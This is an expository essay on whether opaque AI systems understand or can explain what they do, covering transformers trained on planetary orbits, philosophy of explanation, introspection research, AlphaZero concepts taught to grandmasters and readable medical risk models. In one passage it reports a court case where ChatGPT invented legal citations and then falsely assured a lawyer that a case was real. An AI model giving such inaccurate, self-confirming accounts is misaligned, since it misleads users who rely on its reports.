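Graph networks are specialised tools. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked what would enable an ordinary transformer to learn about forces, and found three assumptions that helped.

The first is that nearby places are alike. Vafa and colleagues' network began with unrelated random vectors for its 7,000 bins, so it had to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained network, they found only a rough map of space, in which points on a circular orbit formed a fuzzy cloud. That makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force. Using fewer bins helped, and giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers removed the problem.

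With ordinary numbers, small errors grew as each prediction became part of the input for the next, until the planet fell into the Sun or flew away. The second assumption is therefore that predictions should be stable. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to recover from small errors.

The third assumption is that only the recent past matters. Over a short interval Δt, Newton's mechanics gives

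next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

Two positions are enough to predict the next one if the network can work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. Liu and colleagues trained some networks that received only two positions and others that received up to 100. They then tested whether they could use a linear formula to calculate various quantities from the networks' internal activity. The table gives the R² for each quantity.

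| Positions the network received | Gravitational force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the networks with a short memory calculate forces as Newton did, while those with a long memory fit ellipses as Kepler did. The long-memory networks predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing on accuracy alone would therefore pick a long-memory network, even though it represents forces less precisely.

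These readings show that the information is in the network, but not that the network uses it to predict. The simulated star had the same mass in every system, so the networks never had to learn how gravity depends on mass. The researchers also knew which quantities to look for. They point out that their method does not produce a formula and would not find a law nobody had thought of.

The paper's conference summary, also titled *From Kepler to Newton*, claims that the correct law is "impossible to learn" without such assumptions. Later experiments suggest that a transformer can make some progress with fewer changes. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and the long memory. They gave the network each planet's position relative to its star and added a training task that links a planet's movement to the change in the network's internal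 activity.

After the networks were fine-tuned on 25 known forces per orbit, their predicted force directions were scored against the true ones, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 a right angle. The average score rose from 0.337 for the plain transformer to 0.544, and from 0.271 to 0.413 when the star's mass was doubled without further training. This is a real improvement, but it comes from a single training run, and the predictions are still far from Newton's law. Angular momentum is constant in a real orbit of this kind, but in the same study it varied more in the forecasts of the most accurate network than in those of some less accurate networks.

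### When no formula turns up

A search for Newton's law inside a network can therefore fail for at least three reasons. The network may use the law in a form that the tools cannot detect. It may use another compact rule, as Liu and colleagues' long-memory networks apparently did. Or it may use several regularities that each work for a limited range of cases, instead of a compact rule.

The second possibility is easy to miss because researchers usually test for a rule they already have in mind. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network trained on simulated orbits without physical labels. Its internal frequencies scaled as orbit size to the power −1.4991, almost exactly the −1.5 of Kepler's third law. A search for forces could have missed this pattern.

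*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts a patchwork model of Mars's path across the sky with an orbital one. The patchwork model joins short straight segments fitted to the planet's recorded positions. The orbital model calculates where the Earth and Mars are on their orbits and derives Mars's direction from that. Both can match the records, but the patchwork model provides no sound basis for predicting Mars's position far outside the recorded period.

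Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned these networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real one. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was the task they were trained on.

The difference matters most for inputs unlike the training data. A network that uses Newton's law, even if the tools are too weak to show it, should still predict accurately for a heavier star or an extra planet. A network that fits ellipses should work for new ellipses but fail when a third body pulls the planet off its ellipse. A patchwork might fail almost anywhere the training examples were sparse, and its accuracy on familiar cases would not reveal this. The same uncertainty arises when a hospital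 uses a diagnostic system on patients unlike those in its training data.

New inputs can help tell these cases apart even when nobody can extract a rule. Christou and colleagues trained their networks on systems with one planet. Adding a second planet disrupted the networks' predictions, even though it had no effect on the first planet's path. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) proposes a more systematic check of whether a network's internal calculation follows a law across the whole range in which the law is valid. It illustrates the check with the Doppler effect in radar, where the law is known. Where no law is known, a user can judge the system only by the inputs that someone has tested, and has little reason to rely on it far beyond them.

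## Whether explaining requires understanding

A network that fits ellipses can predict where a planet will be without representing the force that keeps it in orbit. Language models, by contrast, explain orbits, grammar and their own answers when asked, often correctly, but many people doubt that they understand any of it. Some critics go further and say that these texts are not explanations, because nobody can explain what they do not understand. If the critics are right, it is a mistake to ask a system for its rules, however good the answers look.

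### The argument and its two readings

Most philosophers of science hold that someone understands why a thing happens when they grasp what it depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this idea with the Greek *episteme*, a demanding form of knowledge that required grasping a thing's cause or explanation.

"Grasp" is a vague word, and the philosopher Henk de Regt has tried to make it more precise. *A contextual approach to scientific understanding* (De Regt and Dieks, 2005) ties understanding to theories that scientists find intelligible, and what they find intelligible can change with the context and the period. According to a review of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its typical consequences without calculating them exactly. For example, someone who pictures a gas as molecules in motion can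 see that heating it in a sealed container makes the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, which raises the pressure. They can also see that a larger container would lower the pressure.

De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, described understanding as the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave, and concluded that the theory must be intelligible but need not be true. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, held that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. A chemist of the 1770s who reasoned skilfully about phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, could meet de Regt's standard but not Strevens's.

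With understanding defined in this way, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. An explanation says what the thing explained depends on.
2. To give an explanation, one must say this because one grasps the dependence.
3. A language model does not grasp what its sentences are about.
4. Therefore a language model gives no explanations, even when its sentences are true.

This version requires whoever produces an explanation to understand it. In another version, a statement explains something only if someone who receives it comes to understand. A physicist whose lecture is too advanced for her pupils meets the first requirement but explains nothing to them. A formula from a computer may help an engineer understand why a bridge shakes, even if whatever produced the formula doesn't understand it.

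Few people dispute that to explain something is to state what it depends on, though they disagree about whether the dependence must be causal. The premise that whoever produces an explanation must understand it is harder to defend.

### Correct sentences that track nothing

Suppose a pupil copies from a neighbour's exam paper that the Moon's gravity causes the tides. The sentence is correct, but the pupil would have copied "the wind" if the neighbour had written that. A statement *tracks* its subject if the speaker would have said something different if the facts had been different. The pupil's statement tracks the neighbour's paper, not the tides, so it would be odd to say that the pupil had explained the tides.

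Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's accounts of itself do not explain its answers, because they are only more predicted text. A real explanation would draw on the weights, the activations or the training data behind the answer. If the model has no access to that information, Sarkar argues, its account cannot reflect the process, even by chance. He calls these accounts *exoplanations*, because they come from outside the process they supposedly describe. Claude's account of carrying the 1 when it added 36 and 59 is a clear example.

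He illustrates the harm with a New York court case in which lawyers filed a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. Before they filed it, one of them asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and was in legal databases. That reply came from ChatGPT too, so it added no evidence that the case existed.

Sarkar's argument depends on the assumption that a model has no access to the process behind its output. But GPT-4o's reports about its choices for Macbeth partly tracked the weights behind those choices. Whether a self-report is an exoplanation therefore has to be tested case by case, by changing the process and checking whether the report changes with it.

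Sarkar also accepts that exoplanations can be useful. If a model writes a spreadsheet formula, the user mostly needs to know what the formula does, and the model can describe that correctly without any information about its own workings. The user can check the description against the spreadsheet.

### The Chinese room

The best-known defence of the premise that models understand nothing is the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagined himself in a room with a large rule book in English. People outside pass in Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He uses the book to look up the characters by their shapes and find which ones to pass back. His replies are so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, though he understands no Chinese. Since a computer running a program also matches symbols by their shapes, Searle concluded that running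 a program is never enough for understanding.

Many critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, book and notes might understand Chinese. Searle answered that even if he memorised the book, so that the whole system was inside him, he would still not know what any of the characters meant. The dispute is still open. His opponents think this answer begs the question, because a person who had memorised such a book might contain a second system that understood Chinese.

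Searle's paper discusses a program that answered questions about short stories. In one, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and leaves without paying. Suppose someone passes this story into the room in Chinese and asks why the man left. With a good enough book, Searle would pass back the Chinese for "because his hamburger was burnt". If the story said that the man had forgotten his wallet, Searle's answer would be different. The answers therefore depend on the story, even if Searle is right that nothing in the room understands it.

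Understanding a subject is different from tracking, or accurately reporting how an answer was reached, but the critics' argument treats them as one. The pupil who copied an answer lacked both, and the lack of tracking is enough to explain our reluctance to credit him with an explanation. Tracking is also what a user needs in order to know how a system reached its answer. MYCIN's printed rules provided it, whether or not MYCIN understood medicine, because the program read them from a record of the rules it had tried.

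### Textbooks and printouts

A physics textbook explains the tides without understanding them. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) note that in ordinary speech we can properly say that a theory explains a phenomenon, while understanding always involves someone who understands.

Defenders of the critics' argument can reply that a textbook only passes on its author's understanding. The same reply works for MYCIN, whose rules came from doctors. It works less well for the formula that a symbolic regression program produced from Lemos and colleagues' network, because nobody had supplied the rule for how gravity weakens with distance.

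The defender would give up the original conclusion by replying that the printout explained nothing until a physicist recognised it, because that reply requires understanding from the audience rather than the producer. If a physicist's understanding can turn a program's output into an explanation, a reader's understanding can do the same for a language model's output.

The premise that whoever produces an explanation must understand it is plausible for the act of explaining, which we credit to a person who can answer for what they say, but it is false for the text. A correct account of the tides explains them to a reader who follows it, whatever wrote it. But if the writer doesn't understand the tides, the reader needs another reason to believe the account, since we normally believe a physicist partly because the physicist understands the subject.

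### Skill that nobody has put into words

The converse claim, that someone who cannot explain something does not understand it, would count heavily against opaque systems, but it would also count against much human skill.

Gilbert Ryle argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946) against the view that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can consult a rule well or badly, since they have to choose a suitable one and apply it sensibly. If doing this well required consulting another rule, the person would never get started. Ryle also imagined a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule and maxim he can think of. The weak player might memorise them all and still play stupidly.

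Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called knowledge of this kind *tacit* and summed it up in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright. In a simple model, the curve that balances the fall has

radius = v² / (g tan θ)

where v is the speed, θ is the angle of lean and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres, so the turn has to be four times as tight. Cyclists behave roughly as the formula requires, but hardly any of them know it, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

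Daniel Dennett went further in the same direction, arguing in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) that competence without comprehension is the normal condition in nature. Termites, for example, build ventilated mounds though no termite has a plan of the mound. Dennett also thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is made up of many lesser competences. On his view, the question of whether a model grasps what its sentences are about has no simple answer, because there is no point at which grasping begins.

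Ryle, Polanyi and Dennett were writing mainly about skill, and a critic could grant a cyclist's skill while denying that she understands why a bicycle stays up. Peter Lipton's *Understanding Without Explanation* (2009) is more relevant because it concerns understanding why. Lipton identified understanding with the benefits of a good explanation, such as knowledge of causes or of what must be the case, and argued that people can get these benefits in other ways. A moving model of the solar system can show someone why Mars sometimes appears to travel backwards, even if they could not put the reason into words.

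Another of Lipton's examples is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. If heavy bodies fell faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one would hold it back, so the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than either stone, so it would also fall faster, which is a contradiction. For Lipton, someone who follows this argument understands that weight cannot affect the rate of fall, though the argument does not explain what makes bodies fall as they do.

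In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Khalifa accepts that people can understand something without an explanation, but holds that explanation remains the ideal against which to measure such understanding. In his view, there is always an explanation that would give them all the understanding they already have and more. Newton's laws provide such an explanation for the falling stones. The pull on a stone is proportional to its mass, and so is its resistance to acceleration, so the mass cancels out. Galileo's argument shows that the stones must fall together, but it doesn't show that this happens because two effects of mass balance.

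Khalifa's position suits opaque systems better than either extreme. A system or person that cannot state a rule may still have some understanding. But that understanding is usually incomplete, and it often lacks the part needed to handle an unfamiliar case.

### What people report about themselves

Psychologists have tested how much people can say about their own judgements. In 1967 Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters without telling them that a small artificial grammar had produced them. He then told them that there were rules and asked them to sort new strings by whether they followed the rules. They were right about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Reber called this *implicit learning*. In his later study with Lewis, many people could not explain such choices.

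It is less clear that these people had learned the grammar. In 1984 Don Dulany and colleagues asked participants to mark the part of each string that made it acceptable or not. The marks amounted to simple rules about groups of letters that predicted the participants' judgements well. Perhaps people knew consciously which groups of letters looked familiar and failed Reber's test because the examiner wanted the full grammar. Language models that fail to state a planted rule may likewise have learned a cruder one.

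In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected cases in which people confidently gave wrong reasons. In one study, 52 passers-by at a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had any effect.

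Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation infer a plausible cause for their choice, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing the actual causes. In a related experiment, students rated a job applicant after reading her file and said which details had influenced them. Other students, who had not seen the file, said how such details would influence someone. The two sets of answers were very similar, and apart from judgements of the applicant's intelligence, both were mostly wrong about the actual influences. The students who had read the file therefore mostly failed the outside-observer standard for privileged access.

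These studies do not show that people are always wrong about themselves, because Nisbett and Wilson chose influences that people would not expect. People asked to think aloud during a task often report their conscious steps accurately, such as the numbers they carry in a sum.

People also misjudge whether they have understood an explanation, which is a problem for the version of the argument that requires the audience to understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked 16 graduate students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The students then wrote out step by step how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. Further studies with other groups gave the same result, but the fall was small or absent when people recounted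 the plot of a film or described a procedure such as baking biscuits.

A reader's feeling that they have understood a text is therefore weak evidence that it has explained anything. De Regt's test is better because it measures what the reader can now predict. Mayne and colleagues applied a similar standard to models' explanations by measuring how much the explanations helped a predictor.

### Whether machines face a double standard

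*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that if people cannot see their own reasons clearly, it may be unfair to demand more of machines. A judge gives reasons for a sentence but does not describe the brain processes that determined how much weight each factor received. Research suggests that prejudicial news coverage affects both judges and jurors, however hard they try to be impartial. Courts do not require evidence of what happened in a judge's brain, and Zerilli and colleagues see no general reason to require the equivalent from a neural network.

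Some want explanations of automated decisions to resemble the reasons that people give each other. An insurer might tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if at most 10 per cent of her driving had been at night. This is more useful to her than a description of the network's layers, and someone can test it by running the system again with only that detail changed. The insurer should run that test rather than ask a language model to guess the result, because language models have proved poor at saying which changes would reverse their own decisions.

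Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) provide evidence of the double standard. People demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Young (2022), summarising the work for the British Psychological Society, reports their explanation that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. This would be an illusion of explanatory depth about other people's minds, like the one people have about zips.

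Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but denies that comparing them with machines settles anything. He argues that the important question is what the hidden processes might do. Human processes evolved slowly, are much the same in everyone and have a long record, so we know roughly how they go wrong. AI processes differ from one system to the next and change quickly. A machine might give reasons as plausible as a person's while its hidden process leads to decisions that no person would make. Hill's examples range from the destruction of humanity to new forms of racial discrimination that nobody has learned to recognise.

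Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, add an argument from responsibility, using the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. A faulty sensor gave the wrong angle for the aircraft, and the automatic stability system pushed the nose down. Investigators most needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. The kind of explanation we accept from people, that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it, leaves this out. Engineers can inspect and change such a design far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold them to a higher standard by default.

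Zerilli and colleagues think a double standard that is stricter for AI would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They also want the strictness of any check to depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides.

Their evidence undermines the common demand that a machine give reasons as a human expert would, since fluent reasons are poor evidence of how either one reached a decision. But other differences between machines and people can justify treating them differently. Investigators can copy a model, change one word of its input and run it a thousand times, but they cannot make a judge hear the same case afresh. Every copy of a model also shares the same faults, so its mistakes spread differently from a person's. It is reasonable to ask for more information about machines because more is available and less is known about how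 they fail.

### Concepts from AlphaZero

People sometimes pass on tacit skills by example, as when an apprentice watches a master. A study of chess tested whether people can learn from a machine in the same way. It used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Earlier, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many familiar human concepts could be read from the network's activity, although the network had never seen a human game.

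Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. At each move, AlphaZero's search provides a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a list of weights *v* that is as sparse as possible and gives the preferred line the higher total:

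minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + … such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the network's activity at a position in the preferred line, z⁻ is its activity at the same step of a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the activity is just three numbers, which are (4, 2, 1) in the preferred line and (4, 1, 3) in the rejected one at the first step, then (3, 5, 2) and (5, 2, 2) at the second. The weights (0, 1, 0) satisfy the condition because the preferred line has the higher total at both steps, 2 against 1 and then 5 against 2. Putting all the weight on the first or the third number would fail. If a plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

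The researchers looked for unusual ideas in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the other. The researchers then filtered the results in two ways.

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in less than 20 per cent of a concept's example positions. They trained this "student" on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Students improved much more with these examples than with random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
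- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each concept's direction from patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both. A direction counts as "novel" here if human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, capture it less well. A human player may still have had the idea before.

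### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random. They gave the players no names or descriptions of the concepts, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

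| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On average, the players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error must be at least 0.3, given whole-number changes and this mix of rises and falls. The average gain would still be more than twice that, but it is less certain than they report.

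Schut and colleagues describe no control group, which is a more serious weakness. The players may have learned the concepts, or only that the answer in this study was usually a strange-looking move. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility, though they think that such experienced players are less open to it. A comparison group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The researchers made a similar comparison when they taught the student networks. With the grandmasters, in what they call a proof of concept, they preferred to spread the players' limited time over as many concepts as possible. Each player therefore had a different set, and no result could be checked against another player's.

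In one of the puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to another square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The seemingly wasted move helps White because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the training and two of the four afterwards.

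A player who follows this line grasps what the sacrifice depends on, and anyone can state it in a sentence. So the moves explained individual positions to the grandmasters, but nobody has stated what the positions for one concept have in common. The researchers offer descriptions, such as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve piece placement, but they warn that these may miss much of the concept and say that the common element is not obvious. They also mapped how the concept related to known ones, such as control of space, but the mapping gives only hints, not a rule.

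If the gains are real, they fit Ryle's account of the chess player better than the view that knowledge depends on a stated rule. AlphaZero gave no reasons, and the people who chose the examples could not fully say what players could learn from them. The grandmasters would then have some of AlphaZero's knowledge, in a form nearly as hard to put into words. They could use it and pass it on by showing more positions, but another player could not check it by reading it.

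The method also depends on special features of chess. Anyone who doubts an AlphaZero move can play on from the position against a strong program and see who wins, so the grandmasters did not have to trust the examples without checking them. And Schut and colleagues taught only the ideas that passed their filters. Some of the candidates they removed may have been noise or ideas that weaker versions of AlphaZero already had, but others may have been real knowledge that a few dozen examples cannot convey.

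## Relying on medical predictions without a stated rule

The grandmasters could test AlphaZero's ideas by playing on from a position, but doctors cannot send the same patient both home and to intensive care and compare the results. If they act on a prediction without knowing the rule behind it, they need other evidence that it is right, usually the system's record with earlier patients. But in the 1990s, researchers on one project decided that a system was too risky to use despite its excellent record.

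### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of records, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each fact about a patient a fixed weight and adds them up. AUC, the usual measure, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

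Another method in the project produced readable rules, including the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

The researchers inferred that the neural network must have learned the same pattern, although nobody had found this rule inside it. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without the patients who had asthma, but they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had thought of. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, may also get especially intensive treatment, and a network could learn to predict a lower risk for them because they are pregnant. The researchers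 chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

### Reading and editing a risk score

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and tried a newer kind of readable model. A generalised additive model gives each fact about the patient its own score and adds the scores together:

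log odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

Each *x* is a fact such as age or temperature, and β₀ sets the average risk. Each *f* is a curve whose shape the program learns from the data, whereas logistic regression allows only straight lines. A few terms, like the last one shown, depend on two facts. Researchers can plot every term and see what it adds to the risk. In this model, the score for age rises from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to 0.35 at age 85 and above, and a fever over 41.5 °C adds at least a full point.

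The plot for asthma showed the same pattern as before. To see what editing the plot does, suppose that asthma contributes −0.3 and that an 86-year-old patient has asthma, a very high fever, and scores of zero for everything else.

| | As learned | Asthma term removed | Asthma term reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk (β₀) | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Fever | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
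| Asthma | −0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Total (log odds) | −1.15 | −0.85 | −0.55 |
| Probability of death | 24% | 30% | 37% |

The plots also revealed two patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also got earlier or more intensive care. Checking that explanation requires knowledge of how hospitals treat such patients, which the plots don't provide.

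Caruana and colleagues got a readable model without giving up accuracy. It did slightly better than random forests and LogitBoost, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

| Model | AUC on pneumonia patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model, one fact per term | 0.854 |
| Additive model, with some pairs | 0.858 |

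The neural networks of the 1990s outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records, so they would have performed about as well as the best additive model.

### Why the test patients did not reveal the danger

Researchers normally test a model on patients whose records they kept out of its training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its examples, but it could not have exposed the asthma rule. The test patients came from the same set of records, so those with asthma had also gone to intensive care and done well.

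Suppose that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20 per cent would die at home. A model that predicts a 5 per cent risk will look accurate on test patients who received intensive care. If a hospital uses the prediction to send 1,000 such patients home, about 200 will die instead of 50, so the hospital's decision will have made the prediction false. Correcting the model before using it would prevent the extra deaths, but it would make the model's test score worse.

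In a 2017 talk, Caruana described an imaginary model that was trained on a million patients and had an AUC of 0.95. He said it would still be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

### Telling sex from a photograph of the eye

The asthma rule was easy to state once someone had a readable model, but in another medical case researchers have been trying for years to find out what a network uses. An eye specialist looking at a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, cannot normally tell whether the patient is a man or a woman. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin et al., 2017) reports that networks trained on data from 284,335 patients could tell, with an AUC of 0.97. The networks also estimated age to within about three years, but they were much worse at predicting heart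 attacks and similar events, with an AUC of 0.70.

Poplin and colleagues reported that the networks used different parts of the eye, such as the blood vessels or the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), for different predictions. Knowing which part a network uses is not enough to state its rule. A doctor who knows that a network relies on the optic disc to predict a patient's sex still does not know how men's discs differ from women's.

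In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result (*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*). Korot, Pontikos and colleagues came close in 2021 with a tool that requires no programming (*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*). *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives their AUC as 0.93 and reports that the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, was important to the predictions. It also describes a network by Munk and colleagues for which the optic disc was important.

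A 2025 study of people with diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, used heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the output. In women the maps mostly highlighted the area around the fovea, and in men the optic disc and outer blood vessels. These studies used different networks and patients, so their findings may be compatible, but together they do not provide a rule. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still called the features behind the prediction "elusive".

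*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* summarises the findings of other researchers who started from features that doctors had already named. Women's retinas reflected more green and blue than men's, their optic discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea. A logistic regression on measurements like these predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78 in young adults.

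| What made the prediction | AUC for sex |
|---|---|
| Network of Poplin and colleagues, photographs | 0.97 |
| Network of Korot and colleagues, photographs | 0.93 |
| Network of Munk and colleagues, photographs | 0.80 |
| Network of Munk and colleagues, three-dimensional scans | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression on named features | 0.78 |

A doctor could learn these named differences but, judging by eye, might do worse than a formula that weighs exact measurements. Given one man's retina and one woman's, the formula would confuse which was which about 22 times in 100, and the best network about 3 times. The comparison is rough because the two were tested on different groups of people. The formula's score also measures how well it tells the sexes apart, not how closely it matches any network. The networks may use the same differences more precisely, or use others that nobody has named.

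A network's prediction of a patient's sex is easy to check against the patient's records, but doctors don't need it. A prediction that the patient will have a heart attack within five years is more useful, but much harder to check when a doctor has to decide whether to act on it. Views differ on what would justify acting on such a prediction.

### Models that people can read from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She thinks such explanations prolong bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. One reason to agree with her is that a hospital could replace the opaque model with a readable explanation if the two agreed on every patient. Otherwise, the explanation misrepresents the model for some patients, and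 the doctor does not know which ones.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that Rudin has also proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate. According to the paper, this would probably rule out opaque models for nearly all such decisions.

Proving that no readable model exists is very difficult, since somebody might find one next year. Defenders of the rule can answer that the work should fall to the company that wants to sell an opaque model, which would have to make a serious attempt at a readable one. The pneumonia results suggest that the attempt will often succeed when the data consist of facts such as age and temperature. Readable models are harder to build for images, because a pixel has no medical meaning by itself. A doctor would learn nothing from a model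 with one curve for each pixel, and the named features of the retina gave a much lower AUC than the best network.

A model can also be only partly readable in practice. In their second case, Caruana and colleagues predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The additive model scored 0.783, about the same as the best opaque model, but it had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to examine. The researchers instead looked at the six terms that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients. A dangerous pattern could remain among the other terms, but anyone who inspected those terms could see it, unlike in an opaque network.

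### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Opponents of a general ban point out that medicine already depends on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Doctors had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better.

Plausible explanations, however, have also done harm. Surgeons once removed as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer because they believed this would keep the cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Researchers expected large doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped one trial early because more of the people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying than those who weren't. On this view, a hospital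 that rejects a more accurate system because it cannot explain itself will miss diseases that the system would have found. Doctors cannot fully explain their judgements either.

On this view, the model in the asthma case correctly predicted how likely patients were to die given the usual care, which could be learned from its data, and was wrong only about who would be safe at home. The remedy would be to test a system on the exact decision it will support and forbid other uses, as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. A readable model might even make things worse by encouraging doctors to treat a correlation as a cause.

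This account explains well what went wrong but omits how the researchers noticed. They could read the asthma rule, which led them to realise that they had used their data to answer the wrong question. A trial comparing patients admitted based on the model's predictions with patients admitted as usual would also have revealed the problem, possibly through the deaths of some participants. Reading the model first, where possible, is much safer.

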